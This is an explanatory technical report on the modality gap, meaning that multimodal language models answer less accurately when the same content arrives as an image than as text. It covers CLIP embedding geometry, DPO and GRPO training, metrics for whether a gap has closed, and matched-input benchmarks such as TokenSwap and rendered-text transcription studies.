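# The modality gap in large multimodal models and whether preference optimisation narrows it

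## What the modality gap is and how these models are trained

A large multimodal model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL or OpenAI's GPT-5.2, is a language model that also takes images. People show these models photographs, charts, scanned pages and screenshots, and ask questions about them. The same content can often be entered as either text or an image, and the model's answer frequently depends on which is used, even though it shouldn't.

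Matched inputs are two versions of a problem with the same content, one in text and the other wholly or partly in images. For example, a user can type "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls; how many remain?" or send only a picture of that question, in black letters on a white background. The answer is 18 either way. The modality gap is a model's accuracy on the text versions of a set of such problems minus its accuracy on the image versions, in percentage points.

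Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Reading, Not Thinking* on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems much like the baker's. Qwen3-VL-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, solved 93.56% of them as text and 30.71% as images, a gap of almost 63 points. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the same model's gap was under one point. The gap can also reverse. The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about five points higher on GSM8K when the problems came as images, though it did badly in both formats. The gap therefore depends on the model, the problem set and how the images are made, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without all three.

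Drawing the text as an image is one way to create matched inputs. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces single words with pictures of the things they name and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. It defines the gap by the same subtraction, but the match is looser because a picture shows a particular card, while the word "card" can refer to any card.

A model can also be equally accurate on text and images yet get different questions wrong in each form. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) found that InternVL3-14B scored 82.9% on text and 83.0% on images on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But across their four sets of questions, it gave the same answer to the text, image and mixed versions only 78.4% of the time.

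### The older sense of the term

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, used "modality gap" for something else. They studied contrastive models, chiefly OpenAI's CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, in a shared space. Training pulls an image's vector towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of other images' captions. Even after this training, the image vectors and caption vectors remain separated. The researchers took 5,000 image–caption pairs, averaged the image vectors and the caption vectors separately, and found the two averages 0.82 apart, in a space where every vector has length one. In this report, "embedding gap" means that distance.

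Part of the modality gap exists before training. A network with random weights maps nearly all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders start with different cones. Contrastive training then keeps the cones apart. When Liang and colleagues aligned them before training, a gap of about 0.75 reopened, compared with 1.30 without the alignment.

Does a distance of this kind cost accuracy? It need not, and a line of algebra shows why. CLIP picks a caption by multiplying the image vector $x$ with each caption vector $t$ and taking the highest score. Add one fixed vector $c$ to every caption:

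$$x\cdot(t+c) = x\cdot t + x\cdot c$$

The last term is the same for every caption, so the ranking doesn't change, even if $c$ was chosen to bring the two averages together. Adding a fixed vector to the image instead can close the same distance, but the extra term becomes $c\cdot t$, which differs from caption to caption, so the top-ranked caption can change. Both results assume that the vectors are not rescaled to length one afterwards.

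Experimental results agree with the algebra. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) subtracted a fixed offset along the direction that separates images from text in CLIP and its relative SigLIP. Image classification got 2.06 points worse, but search through a mixed pool of images and texts improved. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) compared ways of fine-tuning CLIP. Ordinary training left a distance of 0.88 between images and text, with 51.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photograph-labelling test. Raising the temperature, a setting that softens the loss, cut the distance to 0.02 and accuracy to 15.5%. Their own modified loss cut the distance to 0.12 and raised accuracy to 54.0%. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) shrank the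 distance after training without losing accuracy, and the models' outputs became less likely to change when the vectors were disturbed.

All of that concerns encoders that compare vectors and don't write answers. A large multimodal model passes image vectors to a language model, which can learn to use them even if they lie in a region with no word vectors. An image vector could also lie among the word vectors and still encode a digit incorrectly. Still, among the open models that van Sprang and colleagues examined, those with more similar internal vectors for an image and its matching word also answered more consistently across formats. This correlation between models is some evidence of a link, but better training could produce both, and the researchers leave the question of cause open.

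### From pixels to an answer

Most of these models have three parts, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical set. If the baker's question arrives as a picture, the vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a vector for each. Qwen3-VL's encoder started out as SigLIP-2, a contrastive model, so it descends from a type of model that has the embedding gap. The connecting module, a small two-layer network in Qwen3-VL, then compresses each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into a single visual token of the size the language model expects. Finally, the language backbone, a pretrained language model, takes in the visual tokens together with any typed words and writes the answer one token at a time.

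In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors go into the backbone's context like the embedding of any other token. Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the backbone.

The backbone therefore receives typed and pictured questions in quite different forms. The typed word "rolls" enters as the same vectors every time, and those vectors appeared throughout the enormous amount of text the backbone was trained on. The pictured word enters as visual tokens whose values shift with font, size and position. The number of tokens also differs. For InternVL3-14B, van Sprang and colleagues counted roughly 1,600 visual tokens per question, compared with 160 for the text. A gap in scores doesn't show whether accuracy is lost in the encoder, in the compression, or in a backbone that receives all the information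 it needs but uses it less well.

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) studies an alternative to the three-part design in which models have no separate vision encoder.

### Pretraining and instruction tuning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of data. Developers usually train the backbone first, on text alone. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the larger of its two models, Pro, trained on 27 trillion tokens of text before its vision and audio encoders were added, and on 3 trillion tokens afterwards. The smaller model, Flash, trained on 26 trillion tokens of text before the encoders were added and 22 trillion tokens afterwards.

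A new connecting module at first produces vectors that the backbone cannot use. The Keye-VL-2.0 team therefore trains this module alone first, holding the encoder and backbone fixed so that early errors cannot damage what those two parts have already learned. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) calls this a low-risk first step. The Qwen team does the same for 67 billion tokens, then trains all three parts together for about 2.1 trillion.

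These token counts are a poor guide to how much a model has learned from images, because Qwen3-VL's joint stages also contain plain text and Flash was trained on nearly as many tokens after the join as before it. Still, the backbone has had much more training on text, which may well explain part of the modality gap.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. The next stage, instruction tuning, is supervised training on example requests and answers. For the baker's picture, an example might contain the image and a worked solution ending in 18, and training raises the probability of each token in that solution. The training data contains good answers but no bad answers marked as bad.

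Preference optimisation comes third and supplies that contrast by training on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same input, one preferred and one rejected. Some current models skip this stage. The Qwen team lists supervised tuning, then distillation (training on the outputs of stronger models), then reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) likewise describes seven supervised stages followed by reinforcement learning.

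### DPO, with one pair worked through

In the older way of learning from preferences, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which response people will prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write that this method needs heavy computation and a lot of preference data, and that its training is unstable.

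Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the reward model. They started from a known result: if a model is the best possible one under that reward and that penalty, the reward of any response can be recovered from the model's own probabilities,

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, depends only on the input. Subtract the rewards of two responses to the same input and it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing except probabilities. Write $s(y)$ for the distance that training has moved the log-probability of a response $y$, up or down:

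$$s(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_w) - s(y_l))\big)\big]$$

- $x$ is the input. For a multimodal model, that means the image together with any typed words.
- $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one ("w" and "l" for winning and losing).
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$; $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights.
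- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a fixed copy of the model as it was after instruction tuning.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the objective holds the model to the reference.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs in the data.

The baker example can illustrate this loss with invented probabilities. The preferred response is "4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 30 = 18, so 18 rolls remain." The rejected one is "42 rolls." The reference model gives them log-probabilities of −20 and −14, respectively. The longer response has the lower log-probability because its probability is a product over more tokens. At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference, so $s$ is 0 for both responses and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$.

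After some training, the preferred response's log-probability might have risen by 2 to −18, and the rejected response's might have fallen by 1 to −15. With $\beta = 0.1$, the input to $\sigma$ is $0.1\times(2 - (-1)) = 0.3$. Since $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, the loss has fallen to 0.554. But the rejected response is still about twenty times as probable as the preferred one ($e^{3}\approx 20$), because the loss depends on how the log-probabilities have changed relative to the reference model, not on which response is more probable.

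Suppose instead the two log-probabilities had fallen to −21 and −18. The preferred response has dropped by 1 and the rejected one by 4, so the difference is again 3 and the loss is again 0.554. DPO's loss can therefore fall even as the preferred response becomes less likely.

A further weakness arises when $x$ includes an image. Both responses in the pair share the same image, so a model could lower the loss without using it, by learning that worked solutions are preferred to bare numbers. mDPO, a variant for multimodal models, adds terms to address both weaknesses.

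### GRPO and rewards for correctness

Group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a form of reinforcement learning. For each question the current model writes a group of responses, 64 of them in that work. Each response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far the model may move at once. If four responses to the baker's question include one 18 and three wrong numbers, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are wrong, there is nothing to tell them apart and no signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses a variant of the method, therefore keeps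 only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

*DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a trained reward model, while *Reasoning Curriculum* rewards only correctness. Correctness is judged against a known answer, so if that answer is 18, a response of 18 is right whatever the other responses contain. A preference only ranks two responses, and both may be wrong. But people can state preferences where no answer key exists, for instance between two descriptions of a photograph.

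DPO and GRPO differ less when researchers build preference pairs by checking answers, as *DeepSeekMath* does in its own comparison of methods. The main remaining difference is that standard DPO learns from pairs collected before training, while GRPO keeps sampling new responses from the model as it changes. Neither method checks whether the model used the image, so a lucky guess from the wording of the question counts as fully correct.

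### Measuring whether a gap has closed

Write $T_0$ and $I_0$ for accuracy on text and on matched images before training, and $T_1$ and $I_1$ for the same two after it. Then

$$\text{gap before} = T_0 - I_0, \qquad \text{gap after} = T_1 - I_1$$

$$\text{gap-closure share} = \frac{I_1 - I_0}{T_0 - I_0}$$

The share is the gain in image accuracy as a fraction of the original gap. (Hua and colleagues also report a "relative modality gap", which is the gap divided by text accuracy and has nothing to do with training.) The two measures can point in opposite directions. Here are three invented outcomes for a model that starts at 80% on text and 60% on images, a gap of 20 points:

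| What happened | Text after | Images after | Gap after | Gap-closure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy fell | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 0% |
| Both rose, text by more | 92% | 68% | 24 points | 40% |
| Images passed the old text score | 90% | 84% | 6 points | 120% |

In the first row, the gap halves only because the model got worse at text. In the second, image accuracy improves but the gap widens. In the third, the share exceeds 100% even though a 6-point gap remains, because the formula uses the text score from before training and text accuracy has also risen since then. The share is also unreliable when the original gap is small, since a 3-point gain on a 1-point gap gives 300%.

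Measuring how any training method affects the gap therefore requires four scores from matched inputs, one for the text version and one for the image version, both before and after training. An ordinary visual benchmark, with questions about photographs that have no text version, provides at most the two image scores. If that score rises from 60% to 68%, the model has improved on the benchmark, but the gap may have shrunk, grown or stayed the same.

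## TokenSwap: replacing words with pictures in 42 models

Hua and colleagues replaced words with pictures in questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and compared 42 models' scores on the typed and pictured versions. They then trained two models on text with swapped words and repeated the comparison. This gave them typed and pictured scores from before and after training, all four of which are needed to support a claim about narrowing the gap. The 42 models range from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which now have successors.

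### Building the matched questions

Gemini-2.0-Flash, a Google model, first searched each question and its answer options for concrete nouns such as "apple" and phrases such as "cup of coffee" that a picture could replace. Its instructions excluded numbers, verbs, adjectives and abstract ideas unless they belonged to a clearly visual scene. A Gemini model then generated a picture of each item.

Gemini-2.0-Flash also ran three filters. In the first, it judged each picture separately, with the other pictures changed back to words, and rejected any picture that changed the meaning or made it unclear. In the second, it answered the typed question with and without the chosen words, and the question was kept only if the model got the full version right and the shortened version wrong. The baker's question would fail this filter, because "fills 4 with 12 each and sells 30; how many remain?" still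 gives 18. In the third, the model wrote a caption for each picture, replaced the pictures with the captions, and had to answer correctly again. This left 1,516 questions with 6,946 pictures, an average of 4.58 per question.

The researchers also tested whether people could recognise the pictures. They took one question from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, which gave 213 pictures, and asked two annotators (one of them an author) to pick what each picture showed from four options. The annotators got 92.0% and 89.2% right. The description of the task suggests that these scores overstate how clear the pictures are, although Hua and colleagues call the measure conservative. The wrong options were rarely close to the right one (for instance, "computers" against "doubly linked list"), which made the test easier. The annotators didn't answer the MMLU questions, so there is no human gap to compare with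 the models'.

Annotators misread 8% to 11% of the pictures. If these errors fell at random, between a third and two-fifths of the questions would contain at least one misread picture. The true share is probably lower, because the errors clustered in a few subjects such as virology and chemistry, and the annotators saw each picture without the sentence around it.

### Gaps from 4 to 47 points

Every model did worse when pictures replaced words. The gap averaged 19.6 points (95% confidence interval ±3.3) and ranged from 4.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. InternVL2-8B fell from 76.7% to 29.4% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%.

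That guessing level makes some weak models look better than they are. The smallest LLaVA-OneVision model, with half a billion parameters, has a gap of 16.2 points, while the largest, with 72 billion, has a gap of 45.8. But the small model fell from 40.9% on text to 24.7% with pictures, which is no better than guessing. The large model fell from 90.9% to 45.1%, which is still well above guessing.

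Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, had an average gap of 10.1 points, against 25.5 for the rest. The two groups also differ in age, size and developer, so the averages can't show that reasoning is responsible. Qwen3-VL offers a closer comparison because Alibaba released the same sizes with and without reasoning training. The gap was 21.1 points for the ordinary 8B model and 12.0 for its reasoning version, and 18.4 and 10.9 at 4B. The reasoning versions had smaller gaps even though they scored higher on text, which left room for a larger drop.

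Prompting non-reasoning models to reason didn't have the same effect. Hua and colleagues told three such models to work step by step, gave them worked examples, or did both. Accuracy rose on both text and pictures, but the gap changed unpredictably. Step-by-step prompting widened it by about 3.2 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed it by a similar amount for the 8B model. The researchers infer that narrowing the gap probably requires a change in training. They tested only three models this way, but the Qwen3-VL pairs support the same conclusion.

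Among the open non-reasoning models whose training compute is public, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gap just 2.8 points smaller, and compute explained only a quarter of the variation between models. The fit may be weak partly because weak models that score near chance cannot have large gaps. When the researchers divided each gap by the model's text accuracy, compute explained 81% of the variation, though the improvement for a tenfold increase was still modest.

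### Blank images and drawn words

A picture takes up many more tokens than the word it replaces, so the extra length alone might have hurt the models. To test this, Hua and colleagues restored the typed words in every question and put blank white images of the same number and size in front. In a second control they replaced each word with an image of the word itself, in letters. Nine models took both tests:

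| Model | Text | Text plus blank images | Words drawn as images | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, reasoning | 88.9% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 92.3% | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7% | 71.4% | 69.0% | 52.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3% | 93.8% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
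| InternVL3-1B | 50.2% | 49.3% | 29.7% | 28.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71.0% | 70.2% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

Blank images made almost no difference. Drawn words lowered the first seven models' scores by 0.4 to 7.0 points, and most of these models' gap appeared only with natural pictures. But InternVL3-1B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B did poorly even with drawn words, and natural pictures made their scores hardly any worse.

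For most of these models, TokenSwap mainly measures whether the model can tell which word a picture stands for. A model may get the word wrong because it fails to recognise the object or because the picture is ambiguous, as when a terrier could stand for "terrier", "dog" or "pet". Ambiguity can hardly explain a gap of 20 or 40 points, because stronger models answer correctly from the same pictures. It could explain much of the 4 to 8 points that the best models lose, since people misidentified 8% to 11% of the pictures.

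The gap also grew with the number of pictures, from 13.5 points with one picture to around 20 with several. It was generally larger in subjects such as history, law and medicine than in mathematics and physics, where the important numbers usually remain as text.

### How the choice of questions affects the gap

The filters affect the gap in both directions. Because every question depends on the swapped words, the gap is probably larger than swapping a few words in ordinary MMLU questions would produce. Keeping only questions that Gemini-2.0-Flash answered correctly from text also raises text scores, especially for models that resemble it, and no filter required any model to answer from the pictures directly. The caption filter should make the gap smaller, because it removes unreadable pictures.

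Hua and colleagues left Gemini-2.0-Flash out of the 42 models. To test how much its role in the second and third filters mattered, they reran those filters with GPT-5-mini, which produced a new set of 1,390 questions. Nine models kept the same order, but eight of the nine gaps grew, and the average gap rose from 16.9 to 19.0 points.

On the new set, Gemini 3 Flash's gap rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points, mostly because its text score rose from 92.5% to 98.3%, while its picture score rose only from 88.4% to 90.6%. Its original gap was the smallest in the study in large part because its text score was unusually low, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered more of the original pictured questions correctly than Gemini did. The three smallest gaps on the new set are 7.7, 8.1 and 8.5 points. The 4.2-point figure looks unreliable, though the broad order of strong, middling and weak models looks solid.

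Gemini generated the pictures in both sets. For 376 questions, the researchers compared these pictures with photographs retrieved from a large image collection. Models scored 4.6 points lower on average with the photographs, which often contained distracting details, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

They also swapped words in 73 GSM8K word problems, where models must produce a number instead of choosing an option. The gaps correlated closely with those on MMLU ($r = 0.98$ across nine models), but weaker models had larger gaps than on MMLU. Qwen3-VL-4B's gap, for example, was 32.9 points, compared with 18.4 on MMLU. The best three models had gaps of 4.1 to 5.5 points, or three to four extra mistakes in 73 problems.

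### Training with swapped words

For training, Hua and colleagues took Magpie-Pro, a collection of text requests and answers, and replaced words in the requests with pictures, leaving the answers unchanged. This produced 116,722 examples with an average of 1.75 pictures each. The method is instruction tuning, without preference pairs or a reward.

Three versions of Qwen2-VL-7B were trained. The baseline was trained on a standard set of visual instructions, the second version was also trained on the Magpie-Pro examples as plain text, and the third was trained on the same examples with pictures in them. The vision encoder stayed fixed throughout. The gap was 23.2 points for the baseline, 26.8 for the version with added text and 16.7 for the version with added pictures.

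Comparison with the plain-text version separates the effect of the pictures from that of the extra examples. The pictures narrowed the gap by 10.1 points relative to the plain-text version and by 6.5 points relative to the baseline. The baseline is the fairer comparison for a developer who had no plan to add the text.

A smaller run on InternVL3-8B, with 12% of the data, gave the same pattern:

| InternVL3-8B trained on | Text | Pictures | Gap |
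|---|---|---|---|
| Standard visual instructions | 74.1% | 43.8% | 30.3 points |
| The same plus text examples | 75.3% | 42.9% | 32.4 points |
| The same plus swapped examples | 74.8% | 51.8% | 23.0 points |

Here the gap narrowed because accuracy on pictures rose by 8 points while accuracy on text held steady, closing only 26% of the original gap. For Qwen2-VL-7B, accuracy on pictures rose from 44.7% to 51.3%, and only about 29% of the gap closed.

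The gain did not carry over to ordinary visual benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at those benchmarks would have concluded that the training did nothing. Accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, was 63.8% for the baseline and 63.9% after training on generated pictures. On TextVQA, which tests reading in photographs, it went from 62.5% to 62.3%.

Training on natural pictures transferred partly to reading single words. On IIIT 5K-Word, a set of word images, the score rose from a baseline of 90.0% to 92.0% after training on natural pictures and to 92.7% after training on swapped word images. Training on word images did not help with TokenSwap's natural pictures, where accuracy fell from 44.7% to 43.9%. Hua and colleagues conclude that the training helps only when the training and test images are of the same kind, but in their results natural pictures produced about 70%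 of the gain in word reading that word images did.

### Other matched tests

Another way to match inputs is to use fields that already have both a written and a drawn notation. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) does this for chess positions, molecules, music and graphs. A molecule, for instance, appears either as a structural diagram or as a SMILES string, which encodes its atoms and bonds in a line of letters and symbols. The researchers tested 21 models on 3,200 four-option questions.

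On SEAM, GPT-5 scored 80.4% on the written notation and 63.2% on the drawings, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 82.7% and 57.8%. Three small models did better on the drawings, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 30.3% on the notation and 35.0% on the drawings, but none got far above the 25% expected from guessing. The written notation is also hard for the models because their tokenisers split chess and chemistry strings in unhelpful places. A small gap can therefore mean that a model does badly on both.

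Hua and colleagues compared their gaps with SEAM's for the eight models that took both tests. Accuracy on the two tests was strongly correlated (0.81 for text and 0.91 for images), but the gaps were not ($r = -0.028$). InternVL2.5-8B, for example, lost 37.4 points on TokenSwap and gained 1.3 on SEAM. This suggests that the modality gap may not be a single trait that a model carries from test to test, but it doesn't prove it. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.7, and several of the eight scored too low on SEAM's text to have much of a gap.

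*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents the wording of 1,500 questions as images. In 1,000 of them, a photograph or diagram accompanies the question in both versions, so only the wording changes form. When the wording was an image, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.6 points and GPT-5.2 lost 11.7. Model size did not predict the loss. InternVL3.5-241B lost 13.7 points, while MiMo-VL-7B, after reinforcement learning, lost 0.3.

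GPT-5.2 fell from 83.2% to 70.2% on the 500 questions with no accompanying picture, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.1, lost just 0.4 points in TokenSwap's drawn-word control. Reading one drawn word inside a typed sentence seems to be much easier than working from a question drawn in full, although the models and questions differ too. Font and layout also affect such scores.

In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) also turned whole questions into images, before developing a training method called TIGER. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.6 Flash. With images instead of text, the models' scores fell by an average of 2.5 points on MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems) and 7.5 points on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). All three scored above 95% on the text version of MATH-500, so its problems may be too easy to show much of a gap.

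### The newest models

The most recent matched comparison of leading models comes from chemistry. *ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long problems with figures, then on the same problems with each figure replaced by a written description. Scores are the share of marking points earned. The table shows the whole-problem results alongside those from VISTA-Bench and GPQA Diamond; the researchers calculated some of the gaps from unrounded scores.

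| Test | Model | Text | Image | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 80.3% | 1.6 |
| VISTA-Bench | GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 57.8% | 11.7 |
| VISTA-Bench | Qwen3.5-122B | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 4 31B | 76.1% | 66.0% | 10.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3.6-27B | 73.9% | 65.6% | 8.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.0% | 77.8% | 4.2 |
| ChemArgus | Claude Opus 5 | 61.5% | 53.8% | 7.7 |
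| ChemArgus | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8% | 23.2% | 6.5 |
| ChemArgus | Qwen3.8-Max | 36.0% | 29.3% | 6.7 |
| ChemArgus | Kimi K3 | 34.5% | 27.5% | 7.0 |
| ChemArgus | Grok 4.6 | 33.4% | 33.8% | −0.4 |
| ChemArgus | MiniMax M3 | 26.2% | 27.3% | −1.1 |
| ChemArgus | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 48.5% | −2.0 |

Guo and colleagues overstate their case when they attribute the differences to how well each model sees. Each description contains what a competent reader would take from the figure, so a model given the text has less to interpret. Claude Opus 5's gap also changed sign with the format. The model scored 7.7 points higher with text on whole problems, but 3.2 points higher with images when it answered one part at a time and received the correct result of the previous part.

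The size of the gap varies widely across other recent tests. In *TwinICL* (2026), models learn a rule from examples in the prompt, given as text or images. With 16 examples, six models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families scored between 12 and 29 points lower on images. *DualWorldBench* (2026) tests delivery planning from text or images. When both versions held the same information, Claude Opus 5 scored 13.7 points lower with images, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.6 points higher.

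The gap can disappear when models only have to look up facts. In *Transcribe, Then Reason*, Li and Shi (2026) gave leading models a page of up to 48 invented facts and asked the models to retrieve them. The models did equally well whether the page was text or a legible image of that text. This fits with the small losses from drawn words in TokenSwap and suggests that the larger losses on GPQA Diamond come from more than difficulty with reading.

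Even a model that is equally accurate with images and text may use them differently. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) took questions that each of ten open models could answer from either an image or a text, and planted a false statement at the start of the model's reasoning. The models recovered and gave the right answer 50% of the time with photographs and 86% of the time with written descriptions.

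As of early December 2026, no published matched test appears to cover GPT-6, Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5.5. The nearest evidence is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models, including recent members of those families, 544 questions that most people find easy. Of these, 316 include an image and 228 are text only. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, so the error rate on image questions was at least about twice that on text questions.

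This isn't a modality gap, because the image and text questions are different. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which may have made one set harder than the other. As a partial check, their human results show that the visual questions were not simply harder for everyone. Across the larger pool of candidate questions, people were most accurate on the visual ones (84%) and least accurate on the mathematical ones (76%), the reverse of the models' order.

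The study also complicates the finding that reasoning models have smaller gaps. The researchers scored Gemini 4 Carbon on whether it got every attempt right across a group of similar questions. When they lowered its reasoning effort from high to low, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. This is compatible with TokenSwap's results if reasoning training helps a model work out what a picture means in context, but extra reasoning can't recover a detail the model missed. Neither study tests that explanation.

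A model can also get an image question wrong without misreading the image. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, Liu (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash write out the structure of small diagrams before answering hard counting questions about them, such as how many routes lead from one corner of a grid to another. The model made 144 errors. In 115 of them it had copied the diagram perfectly and then miscounted, and in the other 29 it also failed when given the correct structure as text. The objects in *Humanity's First Exam* are much easier to count, so the errors there may well be visual, but it has no text versions of those questions to confirm this.

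## The same text as pixels: shorter reasoning and lower scores

With rendered text, meaning text drawn as an image, researchers can ask a model to copy out the words and compare the copy with the original, which they can't do with photographs. Sun and colleagues used this check to look for the cause of the gap in GPT-5.2 and six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

The comparison uses seven benchmarks. Five are text tests with questions drawn in black on a white canvas: MMLU, ARC, GSM8K, GPQA (graduate-level science) and HumanEval (short Python programs). The other two, QASPER and SQuAD, have questions about documents that people normally read as pages. QASPER uses scientific papers, and SQuAD uses Wikipedia passages.

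### Separating reading from reasoning

The models received the questions in five forms:

- Pure text: the question and its instructions, all typed.
- Pure image: the same content in a picture, including the instruction on how to mark the final answer.
- Image with typed instruction: the question in a picture, the instruction in text.
- One-pass transcription: the full picture, plus a typed request to copy out its text and then solve the problem in the same response.
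- Two-pass transcription: the full picture, with a request only to copy out its text. The researchers then give the copy back to the model as a new typed question.

If a model fails on the picture of the baker's question but answers 18 after two-pass transcription, it can read the numbers and do the arithmetic, so its failure came from going straight from the picture to an answer. If it also fails on its own transcription, it may have miscopied a number or be unable to solve the problem at all. One-pass transcription also gives the model text to work from, but the model must transcribe and solve in one response, with the picture still in its context.

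GSM8K produced the largest differences:

| Model | Text | Image | Image, typed instruction | One-pass | Two-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.56% | 30.71% | 39.58% | 56.94% | 94.77% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.01% | 42.53% | 49.51% | 73.92% | 87.87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.83% | 96.51% | 85.14% | 77.86% | 68.16% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.30% | 95.30% | 95.22% | 95.60% | 94.47% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.07% | 94.92% | 4.47% | 66.41% | 96.13% |
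| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.48% | 24.79% | 20.24% | 20.09% | 20.17% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.79% | 8.11% | 4.93% | 75.89% | 55.12% |

Qwen3-VL-8B closed its entire 63-point gap when it transcribed the text first, so its low score on this test was not due to trouble reading. The same is true of InternVL3-8B, which scored higher on its own transcriptions than on the original text. The other five models lost almost nothing on pure images or did slightly better, so the well-known GSM8K gap appears in only two of the seven models.

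The transcription tests have their own faults. GPT-5.2 solved 96.51% of the problems straight from the images but only 68.16% after two-pass transcription. It is unlikely to have misread problems that it solved directly, so the procedure itself must sometimes cause failures. On MMLU, two-pass transcription raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score only from 71.01% to 73.61%, compared with 78.44% on text. Misreading may account for part of the gap there.

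Across all models and tasks, the share of words a model miscopied was almost unrelated to its accuracy after transcription ($r = 0.163$). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure counts every wrong word equally. In the baker's question, a harmless misspelling of "baker" counts as much as a misreading of the 4, which would make the answer wrong.

### Answers without working

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to models leaving out written reasoning when the input is an image. Qwen3-VL-8B's responses averaged 618 characters for text inputs and 32 for image inputs, and the tags around a final answer alone take up 17 characters.

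One GSM8K problem asks how fast a hiker must walk the rest of a 12-mile trail to average 4 miles an hour overall, after covering 4 miles in the first hour and 2 in the second. Qwen3-VL-8B calculated that 6 miles and one hour remained and correctly answered 6 when given the problem as text, but it output only "12" when given the same problem as an image.

The best evidence for this diagnosis comes from a test without training, in which the researchers added "Please think step-by-step" to the end of each GSM8K picture. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 30.71% to 86.96%, a gain equal to about 90% of its original gap, and InternVL3-8B's rose from 42.53% to 70.58%. The typed versions did not get the extra sentence, so these scores don't give a new gap under matched prompts. They still show that Qwen3-VL-8B could solve most of the problems from pixels but usually didn't reason through them unless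 prompted. On TokenSwap, similar prompts had no consistent effect, perhaps because longer reasoning does little to help a model that can't tell what a picture stands for.

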